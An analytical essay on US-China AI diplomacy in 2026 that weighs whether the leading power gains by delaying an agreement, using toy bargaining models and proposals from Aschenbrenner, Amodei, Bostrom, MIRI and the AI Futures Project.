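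Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what Trump calls super intelligence, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

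The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he wants AI kept "exactly where it is", while Xi calls for development that always stays under human control. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

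But China was not asking for a slowdown either. In the week before the preparatory talks, its foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and rejected calls from American AI companies to slow down, according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)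 reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

### Does the United States appear to be stalling?

These talks only partly test the theory, because they concern risks and alerts rather than the division of gains, so a leader cannot improve its share by delaying them. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side should use the dialogue to share what it knows about safety, without negotiating or asking for concessions.

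Within about six months, the United States accepted three interim deals that required little of it: the dialogue, the incident channel and the statement on military decisions. But a country stalling to extend its lead would probably have signed them too, because none does much to improve China's position if talks fail. Easing chip controls would improve that position, and the United States has mostly resisted doing so. However, easing them would be a significant concession, because the chips could strengthen China's armed forces as well as its bargaining position.

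No public account of the talks mentions a reference date, which is unsurprising in talks about alerts.

The timing does not fit stalling well. American interest in talks revived just after Mythos showed a large advance in American capability, when a stalling leader should have become less eager to talk. Bessent even presented the American lead as the reason the United States could talk, saying "we are in the lead". The revival more likely came from greater shared danger, and a change of government is a simpler explanation for the earlier lapse.

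The chip restrictions are more ambiguous. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies around the May summit, then tightened other controls in November, when its lead was widening by some measures. This fits a leader becoming less generous as it pulls ahead. But the tightening also followed allegations that a Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Nvidia's chief executive, which would have put pressure on any administration.

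Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is the closest thing to a stated motive for stalling. On its own, it shows that he values the lead, but not that he plans to use it to get better terms later. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying "Whoever wins with AI wins". Someone who believes that may never intend to share the gains. A leader who was stalling would need to have a later agreement in mind, as people who argue for negotiating from strength do.

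China could be stalling as well, as CSIS's reading of Xi's approach implies. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own. Better domestic chips would strengthen China's fallback if talks failed. But the Fudan researchers explain the few orders differently. The American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing and give the US government a share of the sales revenue, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and dependence. Those conditions give China a reason to turn down the chips even if it isn't stalling, so the few orders are weak evidence of deliberate delay.

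There are clearer signs of the optimism Yildiz describes. Bessent said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If officials on both sides believe their own side's claims, each may expect the other to concede more next year. But both have reason to sound confident in public, whatever they believe.

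Mismatched agendas account for part of the slow progress, at least in Geneva. Verification probably matters more for any future limits on weapons than for what the two sides have discussed so far. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun names verification and a lack of trust as obstacles to arms control and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. One of these is how to stop AI from widening inequality, which is closer to the question of how to divide AI's gains than anything the governments have agreed to discuss.

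The September agreement allows the dialogue to cover benefits. China could use it to request a year's access to American models that find and fix software flaws, supplied through a cloud service that the United States could switch off. A refusal would be hard to interpret because domestic politics could also explain it. One analyst cited by MacCarthy and Schonander calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in the United States. It would be better evidence of stalling if the United States refused even to discuss which year's balance of strength should set the terms of a later deal.

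## Choosing between an early agreement and one signed from strength

A leader can also make delay its open policy. Some American writers on AI recommend that the United States build a large lead before offering China a deal. Others think the two countries should sign before anyone knows which will win. Both groups want an agreement eventually and expect the leader to share benefits, so they disagree mostly about timing.

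### The case for waiting

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those countries would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation.

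His main reason is that rivals who know they cannot win have no better option than to negotiate. He also expects an earlier treaty to collapse. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI can be decisive, a state that secretly broke a limit might win outright, and each side would fear that the other was about to cheat.

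A long lead would also leave time for extra safety work. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months on it at the most dangerous stage, but with a lead of only two months it would probably rush. Aschenbrenner does not trust the Chinese Communist Party to use superintelligence with restraint, and he fears that a dictator with robot police and soldiers might never lose power.

He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation and backed the arrangement with military power. But America's main rival was not among the countries that gave up weapons under that bargain. The Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan while America alone had the bomb, and by 1968 it was helping to restrict everyone else. The precedent is therefore better support for making such an offer to countries outside the race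 than to the closest competitor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more gradual version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Only the rival has to wait under this plan. Each country that joins early probably improves the leader's fallback by bringing customers and diplomatic support, and may worsen the rival's.

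Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes loopholes in its export controls and curbs distillation. The company calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and expects talks on safety to go best when the American advantage is large. It argues that a close race would pressure companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions, and adds that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025.

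Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from these policies, though that does not make its argument wrong. A commentary on the website of China's Fudan University interprets Amodei's policy proposals partly as a way to strengthen the company's market position.

Aschenbrenner's strategy looks sound by the waiting test, since a lead of 12 to 24 months would be well above the two to ten months that current tests suggest. But the leader would make its offer when it needs the least from its rival. Once it has clearly won, it mainly needs the rival not to sabotage its projects, and even that matters less as its defences improve. The rival would have no way to punish the leader for breaking a promise of non-interference.

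Aschenbrenner acknowledges part of the danger in a note. He predicts that, for a limited period before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, everyone will have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters. His deal would have to come after the rival has accepted that it will lose, but before it acts on that belief. That interval may not exist, or it may be too short for a negotiation.

### Pacing uses up the lead

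Amodei's position had shifted by September 2026. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow AI improvement so that safety work can keep up. He proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two spent making AI reliably do what its developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

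Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's essay allows democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A lead of two to ten months would not provide that year or two. The United States would need either the much longer lead that Anthropic hopes for or an agreement under which China slows down too. Amodei's argument for more time is therefore also an argument for reaching a deal sooner than his 2024 strategy implied.

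Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successors. Lifland (2026), of the research group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead could provide. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if talks failed.

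Pacing also changes what the leader can gain by stalling. If the leader slows down enough that the fallbacks stay at 40 and 20, it no longer gains by waiting and should sign. Export controls increase the gain from waiting if they let the American advantage in computing power grow while research slows.

The advantage in computing power may matter more than the lead in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. The American lab could therefore give up some of its lead for safety and still expect to stay ahead. If Parrack is right, a leader that kept its chips could accept limits on research without greatly weakening its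 position if talks failed. The lagging party would know this too, so it would probably want the deal to cover chips.

Parrack also warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can steal models or copy research methods. A leader that plans to negotiate from strength in two years has to be confident that its lead will last until then.

### Sharing before the winner is known

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it is better to seek commitments to share early. As the end of the race approaches, it becomes clearer which project is ahead and harder to persuade that project that sharing is in its own interest. Earlier on, every party might lose, so each has a selfish reason to support sharing. Bostrom suggests that AI developers could start with a general commitment to the common good, or with a promise that profits above some very high threshold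 will go to all of humanity. He also warns that governments may not take the subject seriously enough for a formal agreement until the race is well under way.

Suppose the two parties in the running example don't yet know which of them will lead. If they wait a year, the eventual leader gets 715 in total and the other gets 245. If each has an equal chance of leading, waiting is worth (715 + 245)/2 = 480 to each. An equal split signed now is worth 500 to each, so both should sign.

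If one party has a 75% chance of leading, waiting is worth 0.75 × 715 + 0.25 × 245 = 597.5 to it and 362.5 to the other. The favourite now rejects an equal split, but both parties still do better with a 60/40 split, which gives them 600 and 400, than by waiting. In general, a party with probability *p* of leading expects 245 + 470*p* from waiting, so it needs a permanent share of at least (24.5 + 47*p*)%.

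| Favourite's chance of leading | Value of waiting (favourite, other party) | Favourite's share in deals that both prefer to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480, 480 | 48 to 52 |
| 60% | 527, 433 | 52.7 to 56.7 |
| 75% | 597.5, 362.5 | 59.75 to 63.75 |
| 90% | 668, 292 | 66.8 to 70.8 |
| 100% | 715, 245 | 71.5 to 75.5 |

The range of acceptable deals is always four points wide, because a year of waiting wastes 40 no matter who ends up ahead. For parties who care only about averages, uncertainty therefore changes the terms of the deal but does not make a deal possible where none was before. The terms can still matter in practice, because governments find an equal split easier to defend at home.

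The parties also have to agree roughly on each side's odds of leading. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each demands at least 52.7 out of 100, and no division satisfies both. An equal split fails once both put their own chances above about 54%. Such mutual optimism may already be affecting the US-China talks.

Bostrom's argument is stronger if the parties dislike risk. He points out that the resources at stake may be so vast that most people would prefer a guaranteed small fraction to a gamble on everything. A simple model of this caution assumes that a party values an outcome at the square root of its total. With equal odds, a cautious party then considers waiting no better than a guaranteed 44.9 a year, so it would accept any share above that. The range of acceptable deals grows from four points to about ten.

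Now suppose the eventual leader will take everything from next year on. The winner's total is 940 and the loser's is 20, so the average is still 480. But a cautious party would accept a guaranteed 31 a year rather than take that gamble. Early sharing is therefore worth the most to parties who expect one side to gain a decisive strategic advantage but don't know which.

### Will the winner keep its word?

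The obvious objection to signing early is that the winner of the race will ignore the agreement. If the two sides had agreed to an equal split, the side that pulled ahead could get 75 a year instead of 50 by reopening the deal, and the other side could not deter it by threatening to walk away.

For risk-neutral parties with equal odds of winning, signing early can still be better than waiting even if the winner later breaks the agreement. Suppose both are sure that the winner will break it after one year. Each gets 50 this year, and from next year on the winner gets 75 and the loser 25. Each party's expected total is still 500, against 480 for waiting. The agreement earns them this year's surplus, and breaking it only moves money from the loser to the winner, when neither party knows in advance which it will be.

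But a broken deal no longer provides insurance. For each outcome, the next table gives the guaranteed yearly income that a cautious party with equal odds would consider just as good.

| | Waiting | Equal split that the winner breaks after a year | Equal split that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a binding deal, the loser gets 25 a year | 44.9 | 47.3 | 50 |
| Without a binding deal, the loser gets nothing after this year | 30.9 | 35.9 | 50 |

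If the loser would still get 25 a year, even a deal that breaks delivers almost half the benefit. If it would get nothing, a lasting deal is worth 19.1 a year more than waiting, while one that breaks is worth only 5 more. A winner strong enough to leave the loser with nothing is also the hardest to hold to a promise. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen warns that other states may anticipate this and refuse deals they would otherwise want.

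The objection is most serious when the early deal requires one side to give up its chance of winning. Suppose that, in the 60/40 split where one party is a 75% favourite, the other party must shut down its own advanced AI programme. The other party gets 400 if the favourite keeps its word, but only 40 + 225 = 265 if the favourite breaks the deal after a year. It could expect 362.5 from waiting, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 28%.

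For the same reason, Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI. China might worry that it would give up a lot and get little in return. He thinks the United States might have to share power as well. An early deal that both sides could enforce would avoid much of this problem, but one is hard to design.

### Paying for safety with benefits

An early agreement may also have value beyond the gains it divides. Under what Justen calls strategic benefit sharing, the leader offers benefits in exchange for commitments that make everyone safer. He takes one version from Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, in which a coalition of states regulates AI at home, prevents dangerous capabilities from spreading, and shares the benefits with its members to compensate them for the burden. He cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, in which American aid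 rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and strengthened America's alliances and markets.

In another version, the United States would give competitors AI tools that are useful mainly for defence. In return, competitors would promise to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal US models. This is a hybrid of the two strategies, because the leader shares early to protect its lead. The United States could limit what it gives up by offering models a generation or more behind its best, or by slowing down their use. But a close rival whose own models are only a few months behind might have little interest in an old one.

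The AI Futures Project goes much further in its scenario *AI 2040* (2026), in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and safely.

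Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Governments would ban rapid self-improvement by AI, and developers would publish almost everything about how they train their models. Other companies and countries would then catch up, which Kokotajlo thinks is good because it prevents a few people from controlling all advanced AI. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since signing. The United States might build its new centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone.

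That last provision addresses betrayal. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed later would be faster and more dangerous than the one the deal had stopped. Destroying the new centres would return both sides roughly to where they started, so a party that had shown restraint would not be far behind.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and ban dangerous research, while preserving access to current AI applications. Under either plan, the leader would give up most of the growth in its lead, so it would no longer gain by stalling.

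A leader might agree to that if waiting is dangerous enough. Suppose a year without an agreement carries some risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing afterwards, and signing removes that risk. Waiting is then worth 40 plus the 675 the leader expects from later years multiplied by the chance of avoiding the disaster. If the risk is above about 17%, this total is less than the 600 from a permanent 60/40 split. For an equal split, which is closer to what Plan A would produce, the risk would have to be above about 32%.

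Kokotajlo believes that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, so signing is an easy choice for him. A government that put the danger at 5% would refuse. Even if governments adopt Plan A, he still sees a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe. He and his co-authors think there is only a 5–20% chance that something like the plan will happen.

Critics doubt that the plan is ready to sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for making computing power visible and destroying it, but almost none for how the two governments would decide what to permit. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the needed inspection systems do not exist, while the scenario allows about three years to move from prototypes to worldwide enforcement. He adds that the other countries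 in the chip supply chain have interests and leverage of their own. These objections are good reasons to expect a long negotiation, and so perhaps to begin early, but they also support Aschenbrenner's view that a treaty signed now would be fragile.

Like Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo uses the nuclear comparison, but he sees non-proliferation as a case where the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing down at home would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

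### Telling the lagging party to wait

Waiting to negotiate from strength also affects what the rival does in the meantime. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Brakel (2024) thinks China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action if they believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Bauschard cites a similar warning from FP Analytics, a research firm, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. He thinks China could see an overwhelming lead as "a closing window".

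Even if war is unlikely, when one side publicly plans to postpone talks until it has won, its rival learns roughly when its own leverage will expire, which makes sabotage and racing more tempting. Anthropic predicts that people may look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity". A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to think time was short.

The choice also depends on who has influence in the lagging party's government. Brakel described a Chinese debate in 2024 in which the science minister, Yin Hejun, opposed restraint, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Xi had sent Yao a letter of praise that June. If America refuses to negotiate until it has won, people like Yao and Xue will find it harder to argue that China would get anything for holding back.

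A leader might try to calm its rival by announcing fair terms in advance. Suppose it promises to sign at 70/30 next year. If both sides believe the promise, the leader gets 40 + 630 = 670 and the lagging party gets 20 + 270 = 290. Both would get more by signing at 70/30 today, when the leader would receive 700 and the lagging party 300. A leader willing to make that promise should sign now, unless the details will take another year to settle.

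### Conditions that favour each choice

| | Early agreement | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Who will lead | Either side could, and they roughly agree on the odds | One side almost certainly will, and the other will not accept terms that reflect this |
| The lead itself | Rivals may copy it, or the leader will spend it on safety | It will keep growing and rivals cannot steal it |
| Danger of another year without a deal | High enough to outweigh better terms | Small, or no lower under an agreement |
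| Cheating | Each side would notice in time to respond | A hidden breach could be decisive |
| What the deal requires | Restraint that both sides can reverse | One side must give up its programme for good |
| Lagging party's response to delay | Racing or sabotage would cost the leader more than it gains | It has few ways to respond |

For the United States and China in late 2026, the first row does not clearly favour either choice. America has most of the computing power and will probably still be ahead in a year, so an equal split is unrealistic. In the model, a 90% chance of leading leads to an early deal that gives America about 67 to 71 and China the rest. But having the best models by a few months is not a clear win, so Aschenbrenner's condition for making an offer is not close to being met, and China still has plenty of time to respond.

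Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's estimate of the danger of racing should want talks immediately, even if cheating would be hard to detect, while someone who thinks the danger is small but fears a secret breach should prefer to build the lead and the inspection technology first. Parrack's estimate of the advantage in computing power supports early talks more than waiting, because it implies that the United States could offer to slow its research and still negotiate from strength.

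## Writing terms that remove the reward for waiting

Negotiators who want an early agreement need terms that the leader prefers to stalling for a year and will still keep once it is stronger. They can choose which date's balance of power the terms reflect, which benefits to share first, how much to limit the leader's growth, and what a party loses by breaking the deal. Every choice has drawbacks, and some depend on checks that nobody can carry out yet.

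### Fixing the shares in time

A reference date stops the shares from following the leader's rise. If the parties in the running example choose this year, the split stays at 60/40 whenever they sign, so the leader gains nothing by waiting. The date should be in the past. If it were six months away, each side could still gain a permanent 5 a year from every 10 it added to its fallback before then, so both would race to add more. The 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had passed when countries signed in 1968, so a bomb test after the cut-off could not improve a country's status.

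The leader has reason to refuse a reference date, because it expects 715 from stalling and the date would hold it to 600. It may stall over the date instead. A reference date is most useful if the parties adopt it before they know who will lead, or if both already want to settle and fear that slow drafting will change the terms. The resulting agreement is also fragile, because from next year the leader loses nothing if a 60/40 deal collapses.

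A schedule of rising shares avoids both problems. Suppose the leader gets 60 this year and 75 in every later year. Its total is 735 and the lagging party's is 265, each 20 more than if the leader stalled. A permanent 73.5/26.5 split is worth the same to both, but the leader could gain 1.5 a year by reopening it. Under the schedule, the leader gains nothing by reopening, because 75 is all it could get in a new negotiation. Since the figures are fixed, neither side can improve its share by racing.

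The schedule is politically difficult for the lagging party's government, which has to sign a document that cuts the party's share from 40 to 25. Its opponents will call this a surrender. The schedule also depends on a forecast that the lead will keep growing. If the lead stops growing and the fallbacks stay at 40 and 20, the lagging party could get 40 in a new negotiation but gets 25 under the schedule. It would lose only 5 a year by walking out, until the two sides settled again.

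The parties can protect themselves against a wrong forecast by adjusting the shares for part of the difference between the actual and forecast fallbacks. Adjusting for half of the difference would give the lagging party 32.5 instead of 25 if the lead failed to grow. Raising its fallback by 10 would then be worth 22.5 to it, less than the 30 a crash programme costs in the racing example. With full adjustment, the same increase would be worth 45, so both sides would race.

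Yearly interim deals adjust fully, require very little trust, and produce the same 735 and 265 if nobody races. But if each side spends 30 on a crash programme before the next round, the programmes cancel out and the totals fall to 705 and 235. The parties also have to decide what happens if one deal expires before the next is ready. If the old terms continue, the lagging party keeps 40 instead of 25 and has a reason to stall. If the deal lapses, each side loses 15 a year until they agree, so neither gains an advantage.

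A deadline works only if the parties cannot sign after it. A leader that believed this year was its last chance would compare 600 from signing with 580 from its fallbacks alone, and accept 60/40. But an agreement next year would still yield a surplus of 30, so both sides would want an extension. Trump and Xi extended a trade truce by two months at their September summit, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. A late fee has the same weakness, because the lagging party would probably waive it to get a deal. To offset the leader's gain from stalling, the fee for signing next year would also have to be about 128, more than a whole year's benefits.

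A deadline is firmer if the penalty takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. Patell and Guest point to the UN Security Council resolution that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended.

| Terms | Totals (leader, lagging party) | Does the leader gain by waiting? | Value to the lagging party of an extra 10 on its fallback | Leader's yearly gain from reopening the deal next year |
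|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past reference date, 60/40 | 600, 400 | No, once it has accepted the date | 0 | 15 |
| Deadline, 60/40 | 600, 400 | Yes, if it expects an extension | 0 | 15 |
| Permanent 73.5/26.5 | 735, 265 | No | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fixed schedule, 60 then 75 | 735, 265 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule with half adjustment | 735, 265 | No | 22.5 | 0 |
| Yearly deals | 735, 265 | No | 45 | 0 |

The table assumes that the parties keep the terms. If they doubt this, racing regains some of its value under all of them.

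### Sharing in an order the leader can accept

An agreement can begin with the benefits that shift power least, such as money, medicines and cloud access. For technology that strengthens the lagging party, the equal-surplus rule suggests a test for each transfer. If a transfer adds *g* to the yearly total and narrows the difference between the two sides' fallbacks by *h*, the leader's later share changes by (*g* − *h*)/2. The leader can therefore agree to the transfer without compensation if *g* is at least as large as *h*.

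If *g* is smaller than *h*, the lagging party may be able to cover the leader's loss. For example, a transfer with *g* = 4 and *h* = 10 costs the leader 3 a year from next year on, worth 27 today. The lagging party gains 7 a year, worth 63, and can pay the 27 out of its share of this year's benefits, which is 40. A transfer five times as large would cost the leader 135, more than all of this year's benefits, so the parties would have to spread it over several years.

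*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft agreement that would start with confidence-building and transparency and add stricter limits as political support grew. According to the paper, arms control has historically developed this way. Benefits could also be phased in, with each one released only once its safeguards work.

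Gradual release makes the lagging party wait until the end for what it wants most, when the leader needs the agreement least. If every release requires the leader's new consent, the leader can also stall at each one. The agreement should therefore tie releases to dates or to conditions that both sides can observe. For example, a rolling clause could require the leader to hand over each model a year after launch. That would help a country far behind the frontier much more than a close rival such as China.

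Gradual release fails if even the smallest useful transfer narrows the gap too much, because the leader will withhold it regardless of the schedule.

### Limiting the rise itself

The terms so far adjust the payments but do not limit the leader's growth. The parties could instead negotiate over how strong the leader becomes. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would let a shift in power lead to war when it could give up some of its future strength.

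In his model, two states divide a territory over two periods. Their shares of a separate stock of resources, such as weapons, determine who would probably win a war. In the ordinary version, the rising state can offer only territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. The rising state's chance of winning is about to increase from 30% to 70%.

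1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.13.
2. If it waits, it will get only 0.1 in the second period, just enough to stop it from fighting then.
3. Even with the whole territory in the first period, it therefore gets at most 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 by waiting, so it fights.

If the rising state also gives up enough resources to limit its later chance of winning to 60%, the declining state can expect 0.2 in the second period, worth 0.18 today. The value to the declining state of the most generous peaceful offer then rises to 1.18, which is enough to prevent war. The rising state can offer slightly less territory at the start and get 0.77, compared with 0.37 from war. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model if the states can bargain over power, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

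Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their fleets. The United States, whose navy was growing fastest, destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 the European Coal and Steel Community put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a joint authority. The authority could fine violators but had no force of its own. Its main value for security was early warning, since any lasting departure from the rules would look deliberate. Germany could still grow richer, as the authority's founders wanted.

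In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Fuerst (2010) also studies France and Germany after the war. He argues that fear of preventive action led West Germany to reassure France, which then accepted limited German rearmament. His model predicts such reassurance only when the coming shift is large compared with the cost of preventive action. When the shift is small, the rising state has nothing to fear and may do nothing or even use its growing strength to demand more. He interprets German conduct towards France between 1933 and 1938 this way. Three case studies cannot test the model thoroughly, but its prediction makes sense for AI, because a leader that expects no effective response will see no reason to limit itself.

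In the running example, the leader might accept some limits anyway. A ban on crash programmes leaves the balance unchanged and saves each side 30, so both would want it under yearly deals. A limit that held next year's fallbacks to 50 and 15 would change the split from 75/25 to 67.5/32.5. The leader's total would fall from 735 to 667.5, which is less than the 715 it expects from stalling. It would agree only if it thought stalling would provoke a damaging response or its own unchecked progress was dangerous.

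Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which bargaining over power can fail:

- **Some strength cannot change hands.** A state cannot give away its experience or morale. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such qualities work mainly in combination with material resources, which a state can reduce.
- **Some strength comes in large pieces.** A first nuclear weapon is an example. A concession may then be too small to reassure the declining state, or so large that the rising state becomes the one in danger.
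- **Benefits feed power.** If income buys weapons, every division of income also changes the next balance. War can then occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because it will not give up enough today.
- **Others are watching.** A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against the rest.
- **Domestic politics interferes.** In 1930 an assailant tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right considered a betrayal. A new government may also drop the limits its predecessor accepted.

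AI comes close to meeting all of these conditions for failure. Researchers cannot hand over their experience, although limits on chips could offset that advantage for a time. Income from AI buys more chips. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing might be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy whose leaders think only as far as the next election. That would describe a United States pulling away from China, but he warns that this is only a hypothesis because nobody can observe how much governments value the future.

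The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. The draft therefore aims to include almost every country. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

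The paper accepts that this would end the American lead. It also reports that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. A fixed ceiling would still permit ever more capable models, so the paper proposes restricting AI research as well. That is a lot to give up for an agreement whose main purpose is to divide income, though it makes more sense for parties who believe the technology itself could be catastrophic.

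### Promises that hold after the lead has grown

If the parties don't limit the leader's rise, the lagging party may fear that the leader will one day be strong enough to ignore any agreement. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, it would not threaten a rival's survival. They call this a strategy of restraint. The strategy is meant to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so it does not depend on goodwill towards the rival.

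In their signalling game, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the lagging party does not. The leader first chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send. The lagging party then either starts a preventive conflict or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to abuse it.

Suppose abuse is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A preventive conflict lowers each side's payoff by 20, and being dominated lowers the lagging party's payoff by 80. The next table shows an aggressive leader's choice after it gains the advantage, if the signal lowers its payoff by 60.

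| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Result of abuse | Result of restraint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its word | −10 | 0 | Restraint |
| Sunk cost, such as money already spent on safeguards | Now, whatever it does later | −10 | −60 | Abuse |
| Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of those safeguards | Later, whatever it does | −10 | −60 | Abuse |
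| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it shows restraint | −10 | 0 | Restraint |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because the leader incurs them either way, so abuse still leaves it 50 better off. They also do not reveal whether the leader is aggressive or restrained, because an aggressive leader wants to avoid a preventive conflict at least as much and will send any signal that a restrained one would. In Fuerst's earlier model, too, sunk costs have no strategic value when power is shifting, but public promises and steps that limit a state's own gains do.

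Tying hands and reducible costs work here because they change the later choice, but only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from abuse, which is 50 in this example. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a cost that large is hard to achieve.

The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leader may no longer care about its reputation if other countries can't harm it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefits.

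The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A restrained government may lose an election, or the prospect of dominance may change the ambitions of the people in office. Suppose a restrained leader in the game becomes aggressive with some probability and would then abuse its advantage. The lagging party waits only if that probability is no higher than its loss from conflict divided by its loss from being dominated. With the figures above, this is 20/80, or 25%.

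A penalty of 60 would also deter a leader that became aggressive later, as long as abuse was still worth only 50 to it. Changing intentions are therefore most dangerous when the agreement relies on the present government's good character, or when a new government would value dominance so highly that the penalty no longer deterred it.

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave. Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations and a say before any first strike. It could also stop letting the defence secretary restrict reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a few members. These steps would make abuse slower and more visible, but a determined government could reverse them.

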